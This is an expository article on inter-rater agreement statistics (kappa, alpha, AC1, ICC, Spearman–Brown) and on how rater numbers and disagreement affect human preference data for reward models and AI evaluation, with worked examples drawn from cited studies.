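If we draw two of the 14 labels at random without putting the first one back, the chance that they differ is

De = 2 × 7 × 7 / (14 × 13) = 0.538

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.286/0.538, or about 0.47. Leaving out the incomplete pair, on which the raters agreed, would have lowered alpha to 0.37. Fleiss's kappa on the same four complete pairs is 0.31. It differs from the alpha of 0.37 only because alpha corrects for small samples, and the gap shrinks as the number of labels grows.

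Alpha is the natural choice when raters label different subsets of the data or when answers lie on a scale. But it doesn't correct for labels that are missing systematically. If raters skip the pairs they find hardest, agreement on the remaining pairs will be higher than it would have been on the full set.

### When one answer dominates

The most persistent dispute about these coefficients concerns lopsided labels. Consider two sets of 100 items, on which two raters answer yes or no.

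| Both yes | Only rater 1 yes | Only rater 2 yes | Both no | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided set, each rater says yes 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The raters could beat chance by at most 18 percentage points, and they beat it by eight. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.50, and they beat it by 40 points out of a possible 50.

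This is the prevalence problem. Kappa's low value is still informative, as Artstein and Poesio explain, because when one answer is rare, kappa comes close to the share of one rater's rare answers that the other rater also gave. Here rater 1 said no ten times, and rater 2 agreed on only five of those. Kappa becomes useless when a rater gives every item the same answer. If only one rater does this, observed and chance agreement are equal, so kappa is zero however often the other rater agrees. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where kappa was 0.000 on some subsets. If both raters give that same answer to every item, kappa is zero divided by zero. For this reason, *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports agreement and AC1 but not kappa for part of its data.

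AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as a remedy, keeps kappa's formula but replaces the chance term with

Ae = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average share of yes answers. Gwet imagines that raters are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for others. When at least one of them tosses a coin, they agree by luck half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from how balanced the answers are, on the reasoning that people tossing coins would produce a roughly even split. In the lopsided set the chance term is only 0.18, which gives (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.88.

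According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the labels, as if the raters had assigned every one of them at random. In *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, Silveira and Siqueira (2022) compared ten coefficients on all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 items, and recommended AC1 and a coefficient called G over kappa. They point out that lopsided tables are normal in research and that a good measure should cope with them. But G is 2Ao − 1, which is percent agreement on a different scale, so anyone who prefers it is assuming that the frequencies of the answers shouldn't matter.

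The case against AC1 seems stronger. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, observe that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. For a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. Two raters who each say yes to a random 90% of items will agree on about 82% of them, and AC1 will be 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider the lowest agreement possible when both raters say yes 90% of the time, which occurs when they never say no to the same item. Kappa is then −0.11, but AC1 is still 0.76.

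A coefficient can't show that raters can tell the items apart if it gives 0.78 to people who haven't read them. Kappa can show this, but a low kappa doesn't mean that most of the labels are wrong. If nearly every response is safe, two raters can label nearly all of them correctly and still have a low kappa because they disagree about the few dangerous ones. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) sensibly recommends choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with percent agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one other coefficient.

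The same choices could produce both sets in the table. Suppose the 100 items are comparisons between a new model and an old one, and "yes" means that the rater preferred the new model. This gives the lopsided set. If the responses appeared in random order and we instead record whether each rater chose the first or the second response on the screen, the 90 agreements split into about 45 for each position, which gives the balanced set. Kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.80. The lower figure measures agreement about which prompts the old model handled better, while the higher one compares the raters with people who pick a position blindly. A kappa for preference labels therefore means little unless the paper explains how the researchers coded the choices.

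### Preference labels and ties

Most reward-model data follows the second coding. When the order is random, raters choose the first response about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and

κ ≈ 2Ao − 1

Fleiss's kappa and AC1 are almost equal on preference data, so the dispute over lopsided labels mostly doesn't matter there. A modest tendency to choose the first response also has little effect on kappa. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers in the earlier summarisation project corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, which would fall to 0.44 if both raters chose the first response 60% of the time.

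Kappa can't distinguish between different patterns of agreement that produce the same value of 0.46. The raters might see the same clear answer on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Or every pair might have a more popular answer that each rater picks 84% of the time, which also gives agreement of about 0.73 (0.84² + 0.16²).

Percent agreement depends on how ties are counted. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two raters compare the two possible responses in each of 720 dialogues from Anthropic's 2022 data. Raters could say that neither response was better, and did so 20% of the time. The two raters gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if a tie counts as compatible with any answer.

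The more generous count also raises chance agreement. Raters chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37% of the time. People choosing at random at those rates would agree 36% of the time on the strict count and 68% on the generous one. Correcting for chance agreement gives about 0.36 and 0.40, so most of the apparent improvement disappears.

Developers who drop ties before training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would get another figure. The percentages above imply that both raters picked the same response on about 50% of pairs and opposite responses on 19%, so they agreed on about 72% of the pairs where neither rater chose a tie. The same labels can therefore be reported as 59%, 72% or 81% agreement.

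### Strength of preference: weighted kappa

Calling a pair a tie when someone else prefers A is a milder disagreement than preferring B. Cohen's weighted kappa takes this into account by giving each disagreement a penalty:

κw = 1 − Do / De

Do is now the average penalty in the data, and De is the average penalty expected if each rater answered at random with their own frequencies. The usual choice is quadratic weighting, which *PrivDev* (2026) applies both to alpha and to AC2, the version of AC1 for scales. It makes the penalty for scores s and t

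( (s − t) / (largest score − smallest score) )²

Suppose A is coded as −1, a tie as 0 and B as 1. If two raters prefer opposite responses, their disagreement counts as 1, and if one chooses a tie while the other prefers A or B, it counts as 0.25.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 72. Each chooses A 37 times, B 37 times and a tie 26 times. Ordinary kappa is 0.57 regardless of how they disagree on the other 28 pairs. Weighted kappa is 0.81 if every disagreement is between a tie and a preference for A or B, but 0.24 if every disagreement is between A and B.

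Weighted kappa is for two raters. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, using any measure of distance, and it works with more raters or incomplete data. With squared differences, alpha equals one minus the ratio of within-item variance to total variance, so it is closely related to the intraclass correlation (ICC), the usual measure for numerical scores. The choice of distances is the weak point. Quadratic weighting assumes that the steps on a scale are equally large, but raters may not see "slightly better" and "much better" that way. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different values for the same labels, so figures from studies with different scales are hard to compare.

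### Scoring responses one at a time

Developers usually collect comparisons because they believe that people compare more consistently than they score. Ziegler and colleagues based this belief on an early version of their project, which asked for ratings from one to ten. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model improved and raters adjusted to better text. When most scores were sevens and eights, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by giving those numbers.

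Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the belief directly. Their 33 raters, from a graduate computer science course, had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions about what "quality" meant. Each rater judged the same dialogues in two tasks at different times. In one, they scored single responses from one to five. In the other, they compared the two responses and marked whether the better one was a little or much better. The researchers then worked out which response each rater's single scores favoured.

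| Agreement between two raters | From single scores | From comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one tie | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa on the five-point scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that neither format is clearly better, and the figures for the choice support that conclusion. The last row is less informative, because it compares agreement about how good one response is with agreement about the difference between two. The study doesn't refute Ziegler and colleagues, because each person rated a fixed set of 80 responses, so the scores couldn't drift in response to an improving model.

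Changing the format changed many individual answers, as the same person's two judgments of a pair matched only 60% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. In the full data, this is slightly stronger than the agreement between raters within a format. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe it as weaker, which is true only after they remove the pairs on which raters disagreed most. Removing those pairs raises weighted kappa between raters on the five-point scales to 0.70 for scores and 0.72 for comparisons. They take this as a sign of good data, but removing the worst disagreements would raise agreement whatever the quality of the labels.

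They also report that the two formats produced disagreement on different items. Only about 25% of the items with the largest disagreements overlapped, compared with about 11% expected by chance, so there is some consistency. With only two raters per item, an item that divides the public evenly will show no disagreement half the time. So without a repeat of the same task for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the mismatch came from the format.

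### Agreement figures for preference data

The next table makes several results comparable by assuming that raters use each option equally often. The figures for Ziegler and colleagues come from their appendix, which lists 38% and 46% as agreement between raters. Their main text, however, gives the same numbers as agreement between raters and researchers.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
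|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: raters, sentiment | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: raters, summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers, both tasks | 4 | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: screened raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: unscreened raters | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: raters, ties left out | 2 | about 72% | 0.45 |

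After correction for chance, the researchers' 61% agreement on four-way choices and the 73% on two-way choices are nearly equal. The figures for two-way choices are also fairly close to each other, even though OpenAI used paid contractors in 2022 and Dsouza and Kovatchev used students. This is a small set of figures to generalise from, and many preference datasets can't add to it because they have only one label per pair.

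### How precise the figures are

If two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs, the standard error of their percent agreement is about 4.4 percentage points. Kappa's standard error is twice as large, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.63. Samples labelled by two raters often contain no more than 100 pairs.

For most coefficients, resampling (also called bootstrapping) is the safest way to get a confidence interval. The analyst draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. The analyst repeats this a couple of thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Whose Safety?* uses 2,000 resamples, drawn separately within each part of its sample. If several pairs share a prompt, the analyst should resample whole prompts, because related pairs carry less information than separate ones. Ready-made formulas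 can give misleading intervals. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the standard variance formula for Fleiss's kappa, which several software packages included, is not valid for confidence intervals.

Resampling items shows how much the result would vary with other items and the same raters. A claim about raters in general requires resampling the raters as well. If one of five raters is careless, that person takes part in four of the ten rater pairings and stays in every resample of items. Drawing five raters at random with repeats leaves the careless one out about a third of the time and includes them at least twice about a quarter of the time, which widens the interval. The analyst must exclude comparisons between a repeated rater and their own copy, because these would add artificial perfect agreement. This method fails with only two raters, and no calculation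 can show how typical those two are.

### What counts as substantial agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 described agreement as slight for values up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful to practitioners.

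Other scales use different cutoffs. A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but "excellent" on a scale from Fleiss that Silveira and Siqueira reproduce. For content analysis, where researchers code texts by a fixed scheme, Krippendorff first advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80, and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". With evenly split choices, 0.80 requires 90% agreement, and none of the preference data in the table comes close to that. A dataset with 73% agreement is moderately reliable on Landis and Koch's scale but unusable by Krippendorff's standard.

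Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" also depend on how researchers set up the task. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted 100 model responses to personal dilemmas into five categories of blame. They agreed on 66.1%, with a kappa of 0.57. When the researchers merged the categories into two, according to whether the narrator was to blame, agreement on the same judgments rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76, which changed the label from "moderate" to "substantial". Sampling error can also change the label, since the interval for 100 pairs, from 0.29 to 0.63, runs from "fair" to "substantial".

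Applying labels such as "substantial agreement" to AC1 is worse. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, does this, and Vach and Gerke note that many others followed. Under these labels, an AC1 of 0.76 puts the two raters who never said no to the same item in substantial agreement.

No threshold can show whether labels are good enough to train on, either. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well a model would learn. Models could learn from very noisy labels when the disagreements were random, but did worse when the disagreements followed a pattern. A reward model can therefore do well with a kappa of 0.46 if the disagreements are mostly random mistakes. Raters may also reach a kappa of 0.80 only because they have similar tastes.

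## How many raters make a stable average

Averaging several raters' scores can produce reliable data even when individual raters agree little. If nine people score each response and the developer keeps only the mean, the reliability of the data depends on how closely the means from nine other people would match. Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out in *k-Rater Reliability* that many papers use averaged ratings but report only the agreement between individuals, which makes their data look less reliable than they are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can measure the reliability of either a single rating or a mean.

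### Splitting up the variance

The ICC treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + rater + item-by-rater + residual

The item part is how good raters in general find a response. The rater part is how generous one rater is across all responses. The item-by-rater part is a rater's particular liking for a particular response, such as one that offers religious comfort. The residual is whatever would change if the same person rated the same response again. If Vᵢ, Vᵣ, Vᵢᵣ and Vₑ are the variances of these four parts, then

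ICC for one rater = Vᵢ / (Vᵢ + Vᵣ + Vᵢᵣ + Vₑ)

ICC for the mean of k raters = Vᵢ / ( Vᵢ + (Vᵣ + Vᵢᵣ + Vₑ)/k )

These formulas measure absolute agreement, so a generous rater and a harsh one count as disagreeing even if they rank the responses in the same order. The consistency version leaves out Vᵣ and suits a study in which everyone rates everything, because a harsh rater then lowers every mean equally. If different people rate different responses, a response can get a low mean just because its raters were harsh, so Vᵣ has to stay in.

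Both versions treat the raters as a random sample and estimate how well other raters would reproduce the result. An analyst who cares only about these raters can treat them as fixed. Their tastes are then part of what the analyst wants to measure, since the same people would show them again, and only the residual is noise. The table shows how much this choice matters when the item, rater, item-by-rater and residual variances are 20, 10, 40 and 30.

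| What the ratings should match | One rater | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters, absolute agreement | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Other raters, consistency | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| The same raters asked again, consistency | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Most datasets lack the repeat ratings needed to estimate the last row. If each person rates each response only once, the item-by-rater part can't be separated from the residual, so there is no way to distinguish a rater's lasting preference from a passing mood.

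### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose the ICC for one rater is r. A share r of the variance in ratings then comes from the items, and 1 − r comes from everything else. Averaging k raters leaves the first part alone and divides the second by k, so

ICC for k raters = r / ( r + (1 − r)/k ) = kr / ( 1 + (k − 1)r )

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, from 1910. It applies to means of numerical ratings from interchangeable raters. It doesn't apply to the last row of the table, where the raters are fixed and have their own tastes. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

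Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which people score 353 pairs of words for similarity. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Agreement between single ratings from the two sets was 0.574. From this, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.946 between means of 13 ratings, and the measured value was 0.940. Predictions based on only two ratings per pair also followed the measured values closely.

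Preference ratings are noisier. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two responses. One group of Americans read the responses, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. Each of the 94 raters scored both responses in about 20 exchanges from 1 to 100, using a slider that hid the number. The ICC for one rater was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio. Each text response had 8.9 raters on average, for which the formula gives 0.739 and the paper reports 0.738. Each audio response had 9.2 on average, for which the formula gives 0.807 and the paper reports 0.806.

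These matches confirm the arithmetic but don't independently test the formula, because the researchers calculated both figures from the same variance estimates. The WordSim experiment is better evidence because it compared means from separate groups of people.

Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability G:

k = G(1 − r) / ( r(1 − G) )

For text, a target of 0.50 takes four raters, 0.75 takes ten, and 0.90 takes 29. The estimate of 29 is rough, because the 95% interval for the single-rater figure runs from 0.170 to 0.299, which corresponds to 44 and 22 raters respectively. The interval is probably too narrow, because Broukhim and colleagues resampled the responses but kept the same raters.

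### Why the number changes with the items

An ICC depends on how much the items differ as well as on the raters. If a researcher adds terrible responses to a dataset, Vᵢ grows and the ICC rises, even if the raters are no better at judging. Broukhim and colleagues recalculated their text results on two subsets of 30 prompts that they used in follow-up experiments. The single-rater ICC was 0.147 on one subset and 0.085 on the other, so the average rating would need 53 or 97 raters, instead of 29, to reach an ICC of 0.90.

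On the second subset, differences between responses contributed 59 to the variance, differences in raters' generosity 171, and everything else 470. Measuring consistency instead of absolute agreement leaves out the differences in generosity, which raises the single-rater ICC from 0.085 to 0.112. A rater's generosity also cancels out when one person compares two responses, which is a good reason to have the same people rate both.

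Raters who use little of the scale can also produce a low ICC. In one follow-up, participants heard the conversation history in a single voice before rating the responses, and the single-rater ICC dropped to 0.032. Ten of the 22 raters varied their scores very little (a standard deviation under ten points). The variance between responses was 12, compared with 109 for the original audio group on the same prompts. Checking how each person uses the slider would cost less than adding enough raters of this sort to get a reliable mean.

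*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports even less encouraging results for fiction. Seven students from one university read 60 pairs of short stories by recent models and chose the better story in each pair on five qualities. Averaged across the qualities, the consistency ICC was 0.08 for one reader and 0.33 for all seven. Putting 0.08 into the Spearman–Brown formula for seven readers gives 0.38 rather than 0.33, because the formula applies to each quality separately.

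| Ratings | ICC, one rater | Raters for 0.50 | Raters for 0.75 | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio responses | 0.312 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Text responses | 0.241 | 4 | 10 | 29 |
| Stories, empathy | 0.19 | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Stories, narrative complexity | 0.02 | about 50 | about 150 | over 400 |

An earlier study of the same five qualities found an average ICC of 0.24 for one rater and 0.60 for five. Its 97 stories included human writing and the work of much weaker models, so readers had larger differences in quality to notice. They also used a five-point scale, which can record more information than a choice between two stories. The newer study's smaller differences in quality and its use of pairwise choices probably both lowered its figures, but we can't tell from its data how much each contributed.

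The story study also shows how treating raters as fixed can mislead analysts. The readers chose GPT-5's story over GPT-4o's 60.0% of the time when GPT-5 set its own reasoning length. When the researchers resampled the story pairs but kept the same seven readers, GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.9% of the resamples. Once they allowed for differences between readers, the 95% interval for that rate ran from 43.4% to 77.5%. This range includes an even split, so another seven students might not share this group's fairly clear preference for GPT-5.

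### What a high averaged ICC leaves out

If the single-rater ICC is above zero, the ICC of the average approaches 1 as raters are added. With a single-rater ICC of 0.241, the average of a hundred raters has an ICC of 0.97. Another hundred people from the same pool would therefore produce nearly the same means, even though any two individuals still agree as little as before.

The same variances show how well the mean represents one person. If r is the single-rater ICC, a new rater's scores have a correlation of √r with the mean of an unlimited number of raters. For the text ratings that correlation is 0.49, so even a perfectly stable mean accounts for only about 24% of the variance in one person's scores. Some of the remaining variance comes from that person's own inconsistency, which also limits how well any AI judge can match individual ratings. Some comes from differences between raters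 in generosity and taste, which averaging hides. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend reporting the single-rater figure alongside the averaged one.

A stable mean is also weak evidence about people outside the pool. Everyone in the study of text and audio lived in the United States, and the researchers had removed content that might offend. Adding a hundred people from the same recruitment site would make the mean more precise, but it wouldn't show what people in India would prefer.

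A good averaged ICC also doesn't guarantee that the mean picks the right winner within a pair. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers' and listeners' mean ratings picked the same winner on only 53 of 100 prompts, which they take as a sign that hearing a response changes what people prefer. But much of the mismatch could be noise. When they split each group's raters into random halves on 30 of the prompts, the halves picked the same winner only 54% of the time for text and 56% for audio. A separate statistical model did find, though, that the effect of audio varied from prompt to prompt.

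A likely reason for the unstable winners is that the ICC compares all 200 responses with one another. Some prompts get two good answers and others get two bad ones, and these differences between prompts raise Vᵢ. A reward model learns only from differences within a prompt, so the ICC of those differences would be more useful for preference data than the ICC of the scores.

### More items or more raters per item

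Every extra rater on an item uses money that could have paid for a new item. The best split between extra raters and new items depends on what the ratings are for.

If the aim is a model's average score, new items are the better buy. Suppose a developer can afford 900 ratings, each from a different person, and r is again 0.241. Rating 900 responses once each gives the most precise average. Rating 100 responses nine times each multiplies the variance of that average by

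1 + (k − 1)r = 1 + 8 × 0.241 ≈ 2.93

The 900 ratings then carry as much information as about 307 ratings, each of a different response. Rating the same response again reduces only the noise from raters, while rating a new one also reduces the error from which responses happened to be sampled.

Ranking individual responses takes more raters per item than ranking whole models, because each response's mean has to be reliable. Ranking models is closer to estimating an average, since errors on single items partly cancel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt on comparing two models with yes-or-no labels. They found that with a large enough budget, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones, though this depends on particular assumptions about the labels.

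Estimating how opinion is distributed takes the most raters per item. An item with only one label always looks unanimous. If opinion is evenly split, the estimated share on each side has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten raters and five points with a hundred. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates how two comments can get the same majority label of "toxic" even though raters are much more evenly split on one of them.

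In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice with data modelled on several sets of human ratings. They created one artificial model that answered exactly as the human pool would and another with some noise added, then looked for the smallest number of labels needed to tell them apart reliably. They scored the models in several ways, including accuracy, which compares a model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer, and total variation, which compares the full spread of answers.

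In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise by resampling real ratings. Where the data allowed, they kept track of which labels came from the same person. They measured the full spread with Jensen–Shannon distance. The table gives the total number of labels needed, followed by the number of raters per item that worked best with that total.

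| Ratings | Accuracy, 2025 | Accuracy, 2026 | Full spread, 2025 | Full spread, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500; 1 | 2,500; 1 | 1,000; 120 | 1,000; 10 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000; 1 | 5,000; 40 | 500; 80 | 1,000; 100 |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500; 2 | 10,000; 100 | 1,000; 140 | 1,000; 60 |

In both papers, measures of the full spread did best with at least ten raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied numerical predictions on seven datasets and also found that adding raters often helped more than adding items. The results for accuracy are less consistent. The 2025 simulation favoured one or two raters per item on all three datasets, but the 2026 simulation favoured 40 and 100 on two of them.

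Accounting for which rater gave each label also increased the number of labels the evaluations needed. On the toxicity data, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, the number needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, because treating one person's labels as independent had made the comparison look far more certain than it was.

The recommended numbers of raters call for some caution. With 80 raters per item, 500 labels cover about six items. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model's errors are scattered at random, so any few items will reveal them. A real model may fail only on medical questions or only in Hindi, and six items would probably miss this. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it didn't test other kinds of error or check the results with newly collected data. The recommended number also depends on the measure of success. For total variation on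 the same three datasets, 80 to 140 raters per item gave the strongest evidence of a difference between the models, but five to seven gave the narrowest confidence intervals.

Developers can vary the number of raters by item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more people to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus. Broukhim and colleagues tried using an AI judge to tell the two kinds apart. On the text prompts where GPT-4o's scores for the two responses differed most, a single rater picked the same winner as the full panel 78% of the time, compared with 49% where the scores were closest. They propose using two raters instead of three on the prompts with clearly different scores, which cuts the cost of rating those prompts by a third. This is sensible if the developer only needs a winner, but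 riskier if they need the distribution of opinion, because two raters will often miss a minority view on a prompt that looks clear from the AI judge's scores.

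## What disagreement between raters means

Suppose that two groups of raters compare the same pairs of responses. Two people from the same group agree 90% of the time, while two people from different groups agree 30% of the time. A developer who hires from only one group gets a kappa of about 0.80, assuming evenly split choices. If the developer hires equally from both, two randomly chosen raters come from the same group about half the time, so they agree on

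0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

of the pairs, and kappa is about 0.20. The raters in both pools are equally careful.

With an 80/20 mix, agreement would be about 71% and kappa 0.42. Both figures are ordinary for preference data, so a kappa like this could come from a pool with a minority that usually prefers the other response, or from a single group of raters who waver a lot.

In each of the three imaginary pools below, two raters chosen at random agree 60% of the time.

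| Pool | Same group | Different groups | Same rater, asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with opposed tastes | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Individual tastes, unrelated to group | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| One shared leaning, applied unreliably | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the last pool, every rater has a 72% chance of picking the more popular response each time they are asked, regardless of their earlier answers. This pool differs from the one with individual tastes only in the right-hand column, and most preference datasets don't include the repeat answers needed to fill in that column.

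Shared errors don't show up in any column. If all raters pick the longer response without reading either one, agreement is perfect everywhere.

### Agreement within and between groups

A developer who knows each rater's group should report agreement within and between groups, using items that both groups labelled. In the opening example, these two figures differ by 60 percentage points. Real gaps are smaller, and some gap will appear by chance however the developer divides the raters.

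A test against random grouping shows whether luck could plausibly explain the gap between groups. The analyst shuffles the group names among the raters, keeping each person's labels together because they aren't independent, and recalculates the gap. The p-value is the share of a few thousand shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The test needs enough raters, because six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With five people in each group, there are 126 ways, and the minimum is about 0.008.

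A program that sorts raters by similarity will find groups even when the differences between raters are only noise, so the analyst has to choose the groups before looking at the labels, or choose them using one set of items and test them on another.

When choices are evenly split, dividing the between-group kappa by the within-group kappa also corrects for inconsistency within each group. In the example this gives −0.40/0.80 = −0.50, which means the two groups' usual answers match on only 25% of the pairs. The observed agreement is higher, at 30%, because individuals depart from their group's usual answer about 5% of the time.

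Raters may differ in taste even if there is no gap between, for example, men and women. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ten of 13 demographic and psychological measures predicted the scores, but all of them together explained only 2.3% of the variance. Allowing the measures to interact raised this to 6.9%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variance lies between prompts, which limits how much raters' traits could explain. Even so, dividing these raters by any one trait would miss most of the differences between them.

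### A check for each cause

| Cause of disagreement | Check | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Attention checks | The rater misses an obvious failure |
| No opinion, or an unstable one | Repeated items | The rater contradicts an earlier answer |
| Wording or order | Reworded or reordered items | The answer changes with the presentation |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Differential item functioning | Otherwise similar raters split on particular items |
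| Fatigue or mood | Timing and session records | Answers drift during a session or a hard week |
| Taste | Repeated items and comparison between raters | Each rater is consistent, but raters differ |

An attention check needs an answer that no reasonable rater would dispute, whatever their taste. PRISM contains some of these checks by accident, because a model sometimes just repeated the user's message. One rater gave such a response 47 points once and 1 point another time. If the "right" answer is only what the designers prefer, the check tests whether raters share the designers' taste, as InstructGPT's screening partly did.

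Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many labels reflect real preferences. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. They estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to distinguish between raters with similar consistency. If a rater makes the same choice 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

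Low self-agreement doesn't always mean that a rater has no preference. A rater who picks A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable.

Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order can also make a bad rater look perfectly consistent. Someone who always picks the response on the left will make the same choice both times. If the developer swaps the two responses on the second showing, that rater will contradict their first choice.

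None of these repeats can detect a rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when others read it as "emotionally supportive". Psychometricians, who design and test questionnaires, look for this with differential item functioning. They match people from different groups on their overall scores and check whether the matched people still answer a particular item differently. Suppose raters in two countries are equally generous overall, but those in one country give blunt, factual answers lower scores for helpfulness. They may understand the word differently, or they may just dislike bluntness. The statistics can't distinguish these explanations, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgments. The developer should rewrite the instructions if raters understand the word differently. Clearer instructions won't make people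 with different tastes agree, so in that case the developer may want to let the model adapt to each user.

Fatigue and mood are harder to study because few datasets record them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) raises the concern that difficult working conditions could push many raters in the same direction. If a share f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing one kind of response by δ, the average preference shifts by fδ. Adding more raters from the same workforce doesn't remove this shift. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives a score gap of about 0.12.

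This is an argument, and the numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about preference raters. They predict that raters will increasingly favour unconditional emotional validation as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires rater identities, timestamps and a record of what each person had recently read. The drift would also have to persist after controlling for changes in topic, instructions and the models being compared. Agreement figures can't show whether this drift is happening, because a mood that all raters share can raise agreement.

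### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure is a poor measure of instability. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the prompt was the same but the response wasn't, so different scores could have been correct. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, response and model. The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure probably comes from a set of 43,933 pairs in the appendix. PRISM raters scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so most of those pairs are probably different answers to the same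 question, which raters were supposed to tell apart.

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. On three occasions, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

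The researchers assigned these categories partly by whether they could imagine anyone caring about the content, so they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Some scores may also have changed because PRISM shows several responses together, and a plain greeting can look worse next to a friendlier one. The researchers examined only repeats whose scores differed by 15 points or more, so the 44 cases don't show how often people gave consistent scores.

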